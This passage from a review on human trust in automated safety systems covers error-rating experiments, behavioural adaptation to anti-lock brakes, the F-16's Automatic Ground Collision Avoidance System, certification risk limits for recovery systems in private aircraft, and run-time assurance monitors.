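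In the first experiment, perfect detection received an average rating of 95. The average fell to 66 when the system missed someone who was hard to see, and to 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. The missed person's position affected ratings much more than their visibility did. Missing a hard-to-see person received an average rating of 36 when that person was on the track close to the train, and 82 when they were far away and off the track.

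Müller told participants that the system's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, but they still judged it partly by whether its mistake could have killed someone. They were also more forgiving when the system lost a person in only two of the ten images.

The second experiment replaced the misses in plain sight with false alarms, such as marking a safety vest or a poster as a person. False alarms received an average rating of 79 and misses 65. But when Müller compared cases off the track, participants rated misses worse than false alarms only if the person was close to the train. At greater distances, they rated the two errors similarly. A false alarm alone lowered the rating by about 16 points in the second experiment. In the third, a false alarm in the same sequence as a miss lowered it by only about 6.

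These results are compatible with the gauge experiment because they measure something different. Müller's participants judged how serious an error was, while Dixon and colleagues measured how errors affected people's work. Müller's participants had no other task and could compare every marked image with the original, so they did not have to discover the errors while working. A train driver could consider a miss far worse than a false alarm and still be more disrupted by false alarms.

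In the images, people who were hard to see were also often farther away, where the train might still have time to brake. The difference between 66 and 54 may therefore reflect danger as well as how obvious the mistake was.

### Behavioural adaptation

A protective system can change people's behaviour even when it makes no errors. Drivers who feel safer may go faster or follow more closely, which offsets some of the safety gained. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. It goes beyond reliance because the person takes new risks as well as checking less.

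The best-known test involved anti-lock brakes. When a driver brakes so hard that a wheel is about to lock, the system rapidly releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel so the driver can keep steering. It adjusts the driver's braking but does not start braking on its own.

*Improved safety through technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes a test in which a Munich taxi company fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its cars and left others, otherwise identical, with ordinary brakes. Over three years the company's taxis had 747 accidents. The accident rate was slightly higher for the cars with anti-lock brakes, though not significantly. Drivers of those cars were somewhat less often at fault but more often involved in accidents that someone else had caused.

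Sensors in twenty of the taxis recorded more extreme braking in the ones with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as passengers on 113 trips found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. The drivers seem to have traded at least part of the extra safety for faster or less careful driving.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde took the experiment as support for a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. Under this theory, safety equipment has no lasting effect on accidents unless people also want to take less risk. Wilde pointed to a further year in Munich, when accidents fell sharply after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records.

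But the accident counts cannot show that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit. Even if the company had divided its fleet evenly, chance could have made one group's accident rate about 14% higher or lower than the other's, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Taxi drivers may also have more reason than most people to respond to better brakes by driving faster.

Later American data suggest there was such a benefit, at least for less serious crashes. Kahane and Dang, in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, because an increase in run-off-road crashes offset reductions in other fatal crashes. Adaptation might explain that increase, but so might the brakes themselves, since they let a driver who swerves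 in panic steer off the road instead of sliding straight ahead.

Inagaki argues that drivers are unlikely to rely on an emergency brake they rarely see work. The Munich results do not refute this, because drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working on a slippery road and learn what those brakes let them do.

### From warnings to automatic action

The experiments on compliance and reliance mostly used aids that gave advice, so applying their results to systems that act automatically requires some inference. Reliance probably carries over most easily. When a warning system or an automatic brake does nothing, the driver cannot tell whether there is no danger or the system has missed it. The students who braked late when Inagaki withheld an expected alert had already come to depend on silence. The students in the gauge experiment checked for misses because the researchers had told them to expect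 many. People have little reason to get into the habit of checking a system that almost never misses.

Compliance applies less directly to automatic interventions, because a person can ignore a false alarm but not a false activation. Once the car starts to brake or the aircraft starts to climb, the person can resist the system or switch it off if the design allows either, and otherwise has to wait for it to finish. Frequent false activations would presumably make people quicker to resist, including when the system is right. The simulator driver who pushed through a stiffened steering wheel and crashed shows how dangerous that can be, although that driver had probably misread the intervention rather than learned to distrust it.

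Switching the system off reduces safety more than ignoring an alarm, because someone who ignores one alarm can still respond to the next, whereas a disconnected automatic brake can't respond to any later danger. In the earlier example, automatic braking prevented more accidents than a warning because drivers responded to only 70% of warnings. If 30% of drivers disconnected the automatic brake and nobody disconnected the warning, the two would prevent the same number of accidents. The laboratory studies do not show how many false activations it would take to make 30% of drivers disconnect the automatic brake.

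## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

F-16 pilots were ignoring or switching off their ground-collision warnings long before the US Air Force installed a system that could take over the controls. Amy Burns, who managed the system's development at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six manual warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

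The Air Force calls an accident controlled flight into terrain when a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot respond to it. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that these accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

### Why warnings failed

Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain that the F-16's warnings had to come early enough for pilots to respond, so they often came when pilots saw no need for them, and pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed the warnings because they had too much to do, were fixated on one thing, such as a target, or had lost their sense of which way was up. Some had passed out in a hard turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and changing the warning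 threshold could not help them.

The Air Force also gave pilots extra training, but this did not prevent these crashes. Neither the pilots' total flying experience nor how much they had flown recently affected the crash rate.

Warnings worked much better in airliners, probably because an airliner rarely heads towards terrain except to land, so a warning 20 to 30 seconds before impact usually means something has gone wrong. A fighter pilot may dive at the ground several times in one flight, and nearly all of those dives are still safe 20 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. The same warning would therefore be false far more often in a fighter, and frequent false alarms produce the cry-wolf effect.

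The unchanged accident rate helped make the case for automatic recovery, although the six systems may still have saved lives if pilots began to fly more dangerously over the same years. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) recount in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that in 2003 the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A Defense Department study in 2005–06 then concluded that fighters could meet this goal only with an automatic recovery system.

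### From prediction to recovery

Engineers had been working on such a system since 1984. The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below the aircraft and so could not detect a mountain ahead. By 1992 they had replaced it with a digital terrain map. The necessary hardware was too expensive for the fleet until the Air Force upgraded its F-16s for other reasons between 2000 and 2005. In September 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its newer F-16s as a software update.

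According to Griffin and colleagues, the system's computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight.

The computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on the terrain map, then scans a fan-shaped area in front of it. In a turn, the fan bends towards the inside of the turn. In a steep dive, the computer scans an octagon instead, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The computer divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain. This simplification makes the system more likely to act unnecessarily than to miss a danger, because the highest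 point in a strip may lie well to one side of the aircraft's path.

Finally, the computer compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain profile. As long as the path would clear every point, the system does nothing, even if the aircraft is heading straight at the ground. Once any part of the path touches the profile, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot. It can wait this long because it predicts the recovery as well as the collision.

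### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of precedence: it must not cause an accident, it must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission, and it must prevent collisions with the ground. The system therefore has to stay inactive when a recovery might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission.

Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's priorities because the system is on board during every flight, and very few flights come close to a collision. An erroneous activation would endanger a pilot who was otherwise safe. Nuisance activations also matter because pilots can switch the system off. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project, which is developing open-source versions of the technology, argues that pilots would do so if it kept interfering, and that unneeded recoveries could also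 distract or disorient them.

The first requirement leads to inhibition, a rule that keeps the system from acting in specified conditions. For example, if the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it does not attempt a recovery, because it might pull an inverted aircraft into the ground. Software monitors check whether the components are working and block a recovery that might be unsafe. However, a sensor could fail during a real emergency, and inhibition would then prevent the system from responding.

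Taken literally, the first requirement would rule out every recovery, because none is free of risk. Burns acknowledged that the pull-up could cause a mid-air collision, and her laboratory was developing a combined system to avoid both dangers. The ranking tells engineers which way to lean when they are unsure, but it doesn't tell them how much induced risk to accept. (In civil aviation, certification turns that question into a number.)

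### The nuisance budget

To meet the second requirement, the designers had to find out when pilots would consider a recovery premature. Earlier work had used height above the ground to define this. In one test version, FlightGlobal reported, the pilot chose a minimum height for the mission. But height is a poor measure of danger, because an aircraft flying level 150 metres above a plain is in no immediate danger, while one descending at 100 metres per second from the same height will hit the ground in 1.5 seconds.

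In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up as late as they were comfortable doing. They then rated their anxiety at the moment they pulled up, which showed the researchers whether they had done so earlier or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues report that a single equation could approximate the results if the researchers measured time instead of height. Pilots would accept a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would clear the ground, an interval called the nuisance budget.

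No warning could have satisfied these pilots. Earlier research had shown that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a warning has to come at least 2 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. But pilots regard any warning more than 1.5 seconds before that moment as a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that designers could eliminate nuisance warnings only by removing the pilot's reaction time, which meant automating the recovery.

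This argument depends on what pilots will tolerate. A warning half a second too early might still be useful, and some pilots might learn to accept one if they thought it would save their lives. But the six earlier warning systems suggest that many would not.

Published accounts differ on when Auto GCAS intervenes. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, put it at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, while Burns said the designers aimed for 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. The figures are compatible if 1.5 seconds is the earliest acceptable time and the system usually acts later. This fits Niedober and colleagues' description of the 1.5 seconds as an allowance for error. The map, the navigation and the predicted recovery are all slightly inaccurate, so the system has to act early enough to cover these errors. If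 the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, an uncertainty of 30 metres in the height of the terrain uses up 0.3 seconds of the allowance.

Waiting also gives the system evidence about the pilot. In the earlier braking example, the car had to act before it could tell whether the driver was about to respond. An attentive fighter pilot would normally pull up before Auto GCAS intervenes. If the aircraft is still diving by then, the pilot has probably not noticed the danger or cannot respond, so the system doesn't need a sensor to check whether the pilot is conscious.

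### Why a harder pull allows a later intervention

The flight tests showed that pilots wanted a recovery to be aggressive as well as timely, and the second depends on the first. The harder an aircraft pulls, the more tightly its path curves and the less height it loses before it stops descending. If it holds a steady speed and a steady pull, the loss is roughly

height lost = v² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ [(n − 1) × 9.8]

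where v is the speed in metres per second, γ is the angle of the dive and n is the pull in g. One is subtracted from n because part of the pull only offsets gravity.

Suppose an F-16 is flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, so that it descends 100 metres every second.

| Pull | Height lost in the pull-up | Latest time to start, compared with 5 g |
|---|---|---|
| 3 g | 273 m | 1.4 s earlier |
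| 5 g | 137 m | – |
| 7 g | 91 m | 0.5 s later |

A 3 g recovery would have to begin 1.4 seconds before a 5 g recovery, which is almost the whole nuisance budget. Pilots who judged the danger by how hard their aircraft could pull would find the 3 g recovery much too early. The calculation leaves out the time the aircraft takes to level its wings. A steeply banked F-16 loses another 100 metres of altitude for every second it spends rolling, so the system has to intervene sooner.

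A conscious pilot can also add to the recovery. Burns said that the first pilot the system saved also pulled back on the stick and reached 7 g, so the aircraft came out of its dive higher above the ground than it would have with the system alone. However, Griffin and colleagues note that the system must at times be able to cancel the pilot's inputs.

### What the test pilots thought

ASASI's 2021 air safety presentation *Distrust of Automation* describes "fierce resistance" to Auto GCAS from pilots. Some of this resistance came from professional pride. Koltai and colleagues heard the saying that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak", and found that some decision-makers still believed that good pilots do not crash. Supporters therefore promoted the system as improving combat ability as well as safety.

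Before the system entered service, researchers surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false activations. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it flew a manoeuvre they knew from their training.

Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how capable they thought the system was and how much they trusted it, both when they first encountered it and at the time of the study. Most at first trusted it less than its capability warranted. Their trust grew with experience but stayed slightly too low on average, which Koltai and colleagues attribute partly to the scepticism that test pilots learn in training.

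The researchers also asked the pilots what level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Most chose level 7, at which the computer acts without asking and then reports what it did. Most of the 15 engineers in a parallel study chose the same level for themselves. The pilots may have been willing to give up more authority than one might expect because Auto GCAS, like the automatic braking that drivers accepted in the simulator, does something the person in control has failed to do.

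These pilots were not representative. They had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years, and Koltai and colleagues warn that helping to develop and test it may have made them view it more favourably. Several also said that their colleagues would benefit from it but they would not need it themselves. A pilot who thinks this way has little reason to leave the system on if it causes any inconvenience.

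### The chevrons and the risk of leaning on the system

Auto GCAS warns the pilot before it starts a recovery. As the danger grows, two chevrons move towards each other from the left and right of the head-up display, a transparent screen at the pilot's eye level, and meet when the system takes over. The system also gives an audible warning.

The chevrons reduce surprise, which may have been part of what drivers disliked about automatic steering in the simulator. They also give the pilot a chance to pull up before the system does. But they show how much room is left, and the test pilots disagreed about whether this was wise. Some feared that pilots would use the display to fly closer to the ground. Pilots who tested whether the system worked as designed typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on.

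The concern had some basis. Three of the 15 pilots said that Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. This would be behavioural adaptation, as with the Munich taxi drivers. The chevrons show pilots how close they are to an intervention even when none follows, whereas drivers rarely see an emergency brake work.

Relying on the system in this way would be a mistake, because it does not guarantee a recovery. It can inhibit itself even when the pilot has done nothing wrong, and its terrain map may be inaccurate. Lyons and colleagues also point out that it was designed for pilots who fly as they did before they had it. If pilots fly lower, they will get into more situations in which they would die if the system failed to recover the aircraft.

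Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons. The experiment would provide better evidence than interviews, since pilots may not notice a gradual change in their habits or may not want to admit to one.

### Studies of operational pilots

Operational pilots had not helped build the system, so their opinions are a better test of whether it is acceptable. In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots and found that their trust was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. Earlier research on automation had identified broadly the same kinds of influence.

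*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* used survey data from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots to test a general model of how people accept a technology. Pilots who found Auto GCAS easier to use tended to consider it more useful, but the relationship was only moderate. Because the survey measured opinions, it cannot show whether making the system easier to use would lead more pilots to keep it on.

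Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, followed F-16 pilots for a year through interviews and found that they generally liked the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. Reports of lives saved strengthened their trust. They tended to blame faults on the hardware rather than the system as a whole, so a fault did not necessarily destroy their confidence. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, false alarms seemed to make students distrust the whole aid. The pilots may have reacted differently because they knew more about how their system worked and had seen far fewer false alarms.

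The researchers were surprised to hear that activations did not harm pilots' reputations. Fear of embarrassment would have given pilots a reason to turn the system off. The study also found that the advance cue could change how pilots fly on operations, so the test pilots' concern about the chevrons remained after the system entered service.

### The record of saves

The system went through a long series of tests before it reached the fleet. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. The tests replayed typical F-16 accidents and also included ordinary low flying to check for nuisance activations. On the last flight, an engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dust from the desert floor without triggering a recovery.

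The first operational save came in November 2014, when a pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. The second came less than two months later, on a training flight over the Mediterranean. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes another case, in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and could not have responded to a warning. The aircraft rolled upright and recovered by itself.

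The official count of pilots and aircraft saved has grown slowly. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* lists 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Each count includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one aircraft carried two people.

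These counts come from organisations that developed the system, but they are credible because Auto GCAS acts when a pilot who has not yet reacted no longer has time to do so. Most genuine activations therefore probably prevented a crash. The exceptions are cases where the pilot was just about to pull up. The counts exclude nuisance activations and misses in operational flying, so they cannot show how often the system intervenes when it should not, or fails to intervene when it should.

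The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. That figure is the share of past accidents the system should have prevented, not its success rate in real emergencies. Griffin and colleagues claim that in tests it prevented all the historical accidents in which the landing gear was up. Their claim does not cover accidents with the gear down, such as when a pilot hits the ground while coming in to land.

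### Has it ended ground collisions?

The FAA VAIL Project goes further, stating that the F-16 had no accidents of this type in the more than eight years since the system was installed, and that the system had cut the rate of F-16 deaths in such accidents to zero. It cites no accident reports to support these claims.

The claim is wrong if it refers to all F-16s. Air Force Magazine describes two fatal crashes just after installation began. In November 2014, Matthew LaCourse became disoriented during an intercept mission and flew into the Gulf of Mexico. In December, William Dubois lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East and hit the ground. The pilot saved over the Mediterranean knew both men and wrote that the system might have prevented their deaths if the Air Force had installed it earlier. It is less certain that the system would have saved Dubois, because he may already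 have lowered his landing gear.

The claim is more plausible for aircraft that carry the system. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the laboratory, told Wetsig that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions, but only for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the newer production versions with digital flight controls. Even for these aircraft, a firm conclusion would require checking whether the system was installed, switched on and not inhibited in every crash since 2014. If investigators left out crashes in which it was off or inhibited, they would learn how well the recovery works but not how well the system protects pilots in practice.

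Older F-16s still lacked Auto GCAS. In 2012 Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 with analogue flight computers, including 400 in the US Air Force. These computers had no software to update, so the engineers designed digital cards to fit into spare slots. Auto GCAS also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which according to Wetsig account for about 24% of F-16 losses. The laboratory had already tested a combined system for both dangers, but aircraft still lacked a suitable data link to exchange their positions.

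### Other aircraft

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, about five years earlier than the Air Force once planned. Weber expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 of these aircraft. The F-22 has a simpler version that starts the automatic recovery at a preset altitude, without scanning the terrain. A single altitude cannot be right for both shallow and steep dives, or for both valleys and mountains, so this version loses much of the benefit achieved in the nuisance tests.

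In 2026 the US Navy decided that it would also begin installing the system on its Super Hornet fighters and on the Growler, an electronic-warfare aircraft based on the same design, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Niedober and colleagues argue that the 1.5-second limit should apply to any aircraft, because differences in manoeuvrability affect only the calculation of the last possible moment. Their tests used the F-16, so experience with the Navy's jets will show whether the same limit applies to Navy pilots.

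Israel is also buying the system for its F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the contract is worth tens of millions of dollars and that installation is about to begin. In announcing the contract, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the same totals as on the company's page.

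## Automatic recovery in private aircraft: how much harm a rescue system may cause

Accidents in US general aviation, which is mostly private flying in small aircraft, killed 414 people in 2019. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) estimate that a properly used terrain-avoidance system might prevent up to a quarter of the fatal accidents. They found no automatic version available for these aircraft.

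Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can approve an automatic recovery system, it has to decide how much danger the system itself may add. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose an answer for single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes) in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*. They wrote this certification roadmap at Blackbird Aerospace, which also flight-tested such a system. The FAA sponsored the roadmap, but it is not FAA policy.

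### A gentler recovery

Unlike an F-16, a light aircraft lacks the thrust to climb steeply over a mountain, and its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g. But it flies slowly, so it can turn in a small space. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives slower aircraft at least three escape manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

The computer keeps predicting all three paths. Suppose a pilot flies up a narrowing valley towards a ridge. First a straight climb would no longer clear the ridge, and later a left turn would hit the valley wall. The computer does nothing yet, because a right turn would be safe. It takes over only when the right turn is about to become unsafe too, and then flies that turn. Hook and colleagues call this rule "last man standing". It leaves the pilot as much time as possible to act first, which reduces nuisance activations.

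A recovery system in a private aircraft has to act earlier than one in a fighter. F-16 pilots accepted a recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. LeClair and colleagues consider 4 to 10 seconds acceptable for a civilian pilot who is disoriented or unaware of the danger, though they base this on limited flight testing. A pilot who is flying low on purpose may find such a recovery much too early.

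The recovery also ends differently. The F-16's system returns control to the pilot immediately, but a private pilot may still be confused. LeClair and colleagues propose that the aircraft keep climbing on the heading at which it cleared the terrain until the pilot takes over. They advise against levelling off, which could send it back towards the same mountain.

### Three kinds of collision

LeClair and colleagues divide the collision risk of an aircraft that carries the system into three parts. Non-preventable collisions fall outside what the system is designed to prevent, such as those that happen with the landing gear down if the system is inhibited then. Unresolved collisions happen when the system tries to avoid the ground and fails. Induced collisions happen when an erroneous activation endangers an aircraft that was safe.

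The risk ratio compares the sum of these with the risk the aircraft would have faced anyway:

risk ratio = (non-preventable + unresolved + induced risk) ÷ collision risk without the system

A ratio near zero means that the system prevents almost every collision, and a ratio above one means that it causes more collisions than it prevents. LeClair and colleagues mistakenly describe the ratio in their text as the risk without the system divided by the risk with it. Their formula is correct and matches the definition in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), a study of airborne collision avoidance.

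Suppose that without the system there would be 2 collisions with the ground per million flight hours. This is plausible, since the FAA's baseline for general aviation is 9.8 fatal accidents per million hours, and a quarter of that is about 2.5. Suppose also that 0.4 of the 2 collisions cannot be prevented, that the system tries and fails to prevent another 0.2, and that it activates 10 times in error, each time causing a collision unless the pilot overrides it. The outcome then depends on how many of those 10 activations the pilots override.

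| Collisions per million flight hours | Pilots catch 95% | Pilots catch 86% | Pilots catch none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-preventable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unresolved | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Induced | 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Total with the system | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| Risk ratio | 0.55 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

If pilots catch 95% of the erroneous activations, the system prevents almost half of all collisions. If they catch 86%, the number of collisions stays the same, and if they catch none, it grows more than fivefold. A better recovery manoeuvre would hardly lower the 86% threshold. Even if the system never failed in a real emergency, pilots would still have to catch 84% of its erroneous activations for it to prevent as many collisions as it causes.

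LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to be good at catching erroneous activations in clear daylight, when they can see that there is no mountain ahead. In cloud, they have to check their instruments to find out whether the system is right, which takes time. If pilots caught 95% of erroneous activations in clear weather but only half in cloud, the system would cause as much harm as it prevented with a fifth of the activations in cloud. But pilots are also more likely to fly into terrain they can't see, so the system would have more collisions to prevent in cloud.

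### The proposed limits

The roadmap sets a separate limit for each kind of failure. Most of the numbers come from FAA guidance on TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners.

| Failure | Proposed limit per flight hour | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | 10⁻³ en route (one in 1,000 hours) | Minor |
| Failure to clear terrain | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000 hours) | Catastrophic |
| Erroneous activation that induces a collision risk | 10⁻⁴ near airports (one in 10,000 hours), 10⁻⁵ en route (one in 100,000 hours) | Hazardous |

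Aviation regulators normally require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. For the smallest aircraft, the usual limit is about one hazardous failure per 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure per million. The roadmap's limit for failing to clear terrain is therefore about 1,000 times looser than usual. Its limit for erroneous activations is ten times looser than usual near airports and no looser en route.

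LeClair and colleagues defend the looser limits by noting that the usual ones assume a normal flight. Ordinary equipment must not turn a safe flight into a dangerous one. A rescue system acts when the aircraft is probably about to crash, so a failed rescue leaves the people on board no worse off. A system passes their test if it would fail less often than an average pilot with the same few seconds left. They say this reasoning applies only to systems that can turn "an already catastrophic situation back into a normal and acceptable one".

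In one hypothetical example, the system takes over at a point from which one flight in 1,000 would hit the ground. If it fails in fewer than one activation in 1,000, the aircraft is safer with the system than without it. But in the other 999 flights the pilot would have recovered alone, so nearly every activation would be unnecessary. To avoid this, the system must wait until a crash is much more likely.

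The example also shows that the limit is ambiguous. It treats 10⁻³ as a share of activations, but the table of proposed limits gives it per flight hour. A limit per flight hour would hardly restrict anything, because it would allow 1,000 failures per million hours. With 2 collisions per million hours, even a system that failed in every emergency would fail only twice in that time. A limit of one failure per 1,000 activations would be demanding.

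The defence works for unresolved collisions but not for induced ones, because an erroneous activation can happen on a safe flight. LeClair and colleagues accept this and say that such failures should be rarer than failed rescues. They also note that the FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX showed a safety system must do more than prevent accidents that would happen without it.

The TCAS precedent is weaker here too. Its limits of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ apply to false alerts, which don't move the aircraft unless the pilot responds. A ground collision system moves the aircraft first, and the pilot then has to notice the error and override it. An aircraft that spent all its time near airports and had erroneous activations at the 10⁻⁴ limit would have 100 per million hours. In the earlier example, pilots would have to catch 98.6% of them for the system to break even.

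That calculation treats every erroneous activation that the pilot misses as a crash, which is probably too harsh. The roadmap relies on the autopilot to make such errors less dangerous. The collision system sends its commands to a separate, certified autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates and within its normal limits, so a wrong command would produce a fairly gentle manoeuvre. The pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately, and a visual and a spoken warning must announce that it has taken over.

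The nuisance limit applies at 1,000 feet or more above mountainous terrain. For continuous flight below that height, the roadmap allows up to one nuisance activation in 10 hours. Regulators need to define a nuisance to apply either limit. LeClair and colleagues found the existing standard for ground proximity warnings too lenient. At a descent rate of 2,000 feet per minute, the standard allows a warning 31.5 seconds before the last moment to recover. At 250 feet per minute, it allows a warning more than two minutes before that moment. Every activation in Blackbird's test flights met this standard, including those the pilots called nuisances.

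### What test flights can and cannot show

Blackbird made 53 test flights totaling 61.3 hours. It carried NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), software that monitors several dangers and can take control to avoid them. EVAA avoided terrain when the pilots re-created real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

But 61.3 hours is far too short to measure the rate of rare failures. If failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r × T is about 3. So even if nothing had gone wrong in 61.3 hours, we could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 3 ÷ 61.3, or about 0.05 per hour. That bound is roughly 5,000 times the en route limit for erroneous activations.

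A system 100 times worse than this limit would still have a 94% chance of completing the same test without an erroneous activation. To show that a system meets the limit, one aircraft would have to fly 300,000 hours without an erroneous activation, or 34 years day and night. Any significant change to the software might mean starting again. LeClair and colleagues therefore consider Monte Carlo simulation necessary, in which a computer runs a very large number of randomly chosen situations.

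Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tested a different version of the NASA software. They simulated 64,493 flights of a Cessna 172, a popular four-seat aircraft, over southern California. They varied speed, bank angle, wind and position at random, and had an autopilot fly the aircraft towards the ground. The system took control 49,804 times and failed to prevent a crash in 771 of those cases, a success rate of 98.45%.

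This is about one failure in 65 activations, or 15 times the rate of one in 1,000. Many of the crashes occurred in very steep mountains or close to the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift. The researchers chose the situations at random, not by how often pilots get into them, so the failure rate in service could be higher or lower. The simulations also helped to identify a weakness in left-turning recoveries, which succeeded less often than right-turning ones (96.6% against 98.8%), probably because the software did not predict the path of a left turn accurately enough.

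The researchers also ran the software on recorded tracks of real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. In 3,377 hours of flying, it would have activated 6,757 times, or twice an hour, and 34% of the flights had at least one activation. Most activations occurred near runways, often while pilots were practising repeated landings. Some were justified, including several during one pilot's emergency landing practice. Others resulted from bad data, such as a recorded altitude that suddenly dropped almost to zero.

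The software already blocked activations inside a rectangle around each known runway, which cut the number of activations in one month of data from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles, so the researchers suggest blocking them within a set distance of any runway. That would remove more nuisance activations, but the system would no longer protect a pilot who was about to hit the ground short of the runway.

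Neither study measured induced risk. In the simulations the aircraft was already heading for the ground, so they tested only whether the system could rescue it. The recorded tracks showed when the system would have taken over but not what would have happened next. To estimate induced risk, researchers would have to introduce faults into simulations of safe flights and model how quickly pilots override the system. The result would depend heavily on assumptions about the pilots. In the example, those assumptions determined whether the system saved lives or caused deaths.

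### Run-time assurance

Engineers normally try to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) describes a method, run-time assurance, that can supplement or replace this process. A safety monitor checks a complex control system while it operates. If the monitor detects that the system is malfunctioning or leading the aircraft into danger, it disconnects the system and starts a recovery function.

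The method is attractive for controllers that engineers can't fully check in advance. A neural network, for instance, learns to fly from data, and it may be impossible to predict what it will do in every situation. Instead of trying to check the whole network, engineers can concentrate on a monitor that checks whether the aircraft still has a safe way out, and on a simple manoeuvre to use if the aircraft is about to lose that way out. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove how neural networks behave. At NASA, Ancel (2022) specifies that the monitor must be independent of the system it checks, and simpler and less likely to fail than that system.

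Auto GCAS in the F-16 works the same way, although it contains no machine learning and the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The monitor does the same job whether a person or a neural network is flying.

A rescue system can also adjust the controller's commands instead of replacing the controller completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of control barrier functions on an F-16 test jet. These mathematical rules can change a command just enough to keep the aircraft within safe limits. A small correction may surprise a pilot less than a sudden takeover, but a wrong one may be harder to notice.

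A monitor protects only against the dangers it checks for. A terrain monitor, for example, will not stop a neural network from steering the aircraft into another one. EVAA has several monitors, and a central program decides which of them may take control, putting human safety before property and property before the mission. Each additional monitor makes the system more complex and can cause more false activations.

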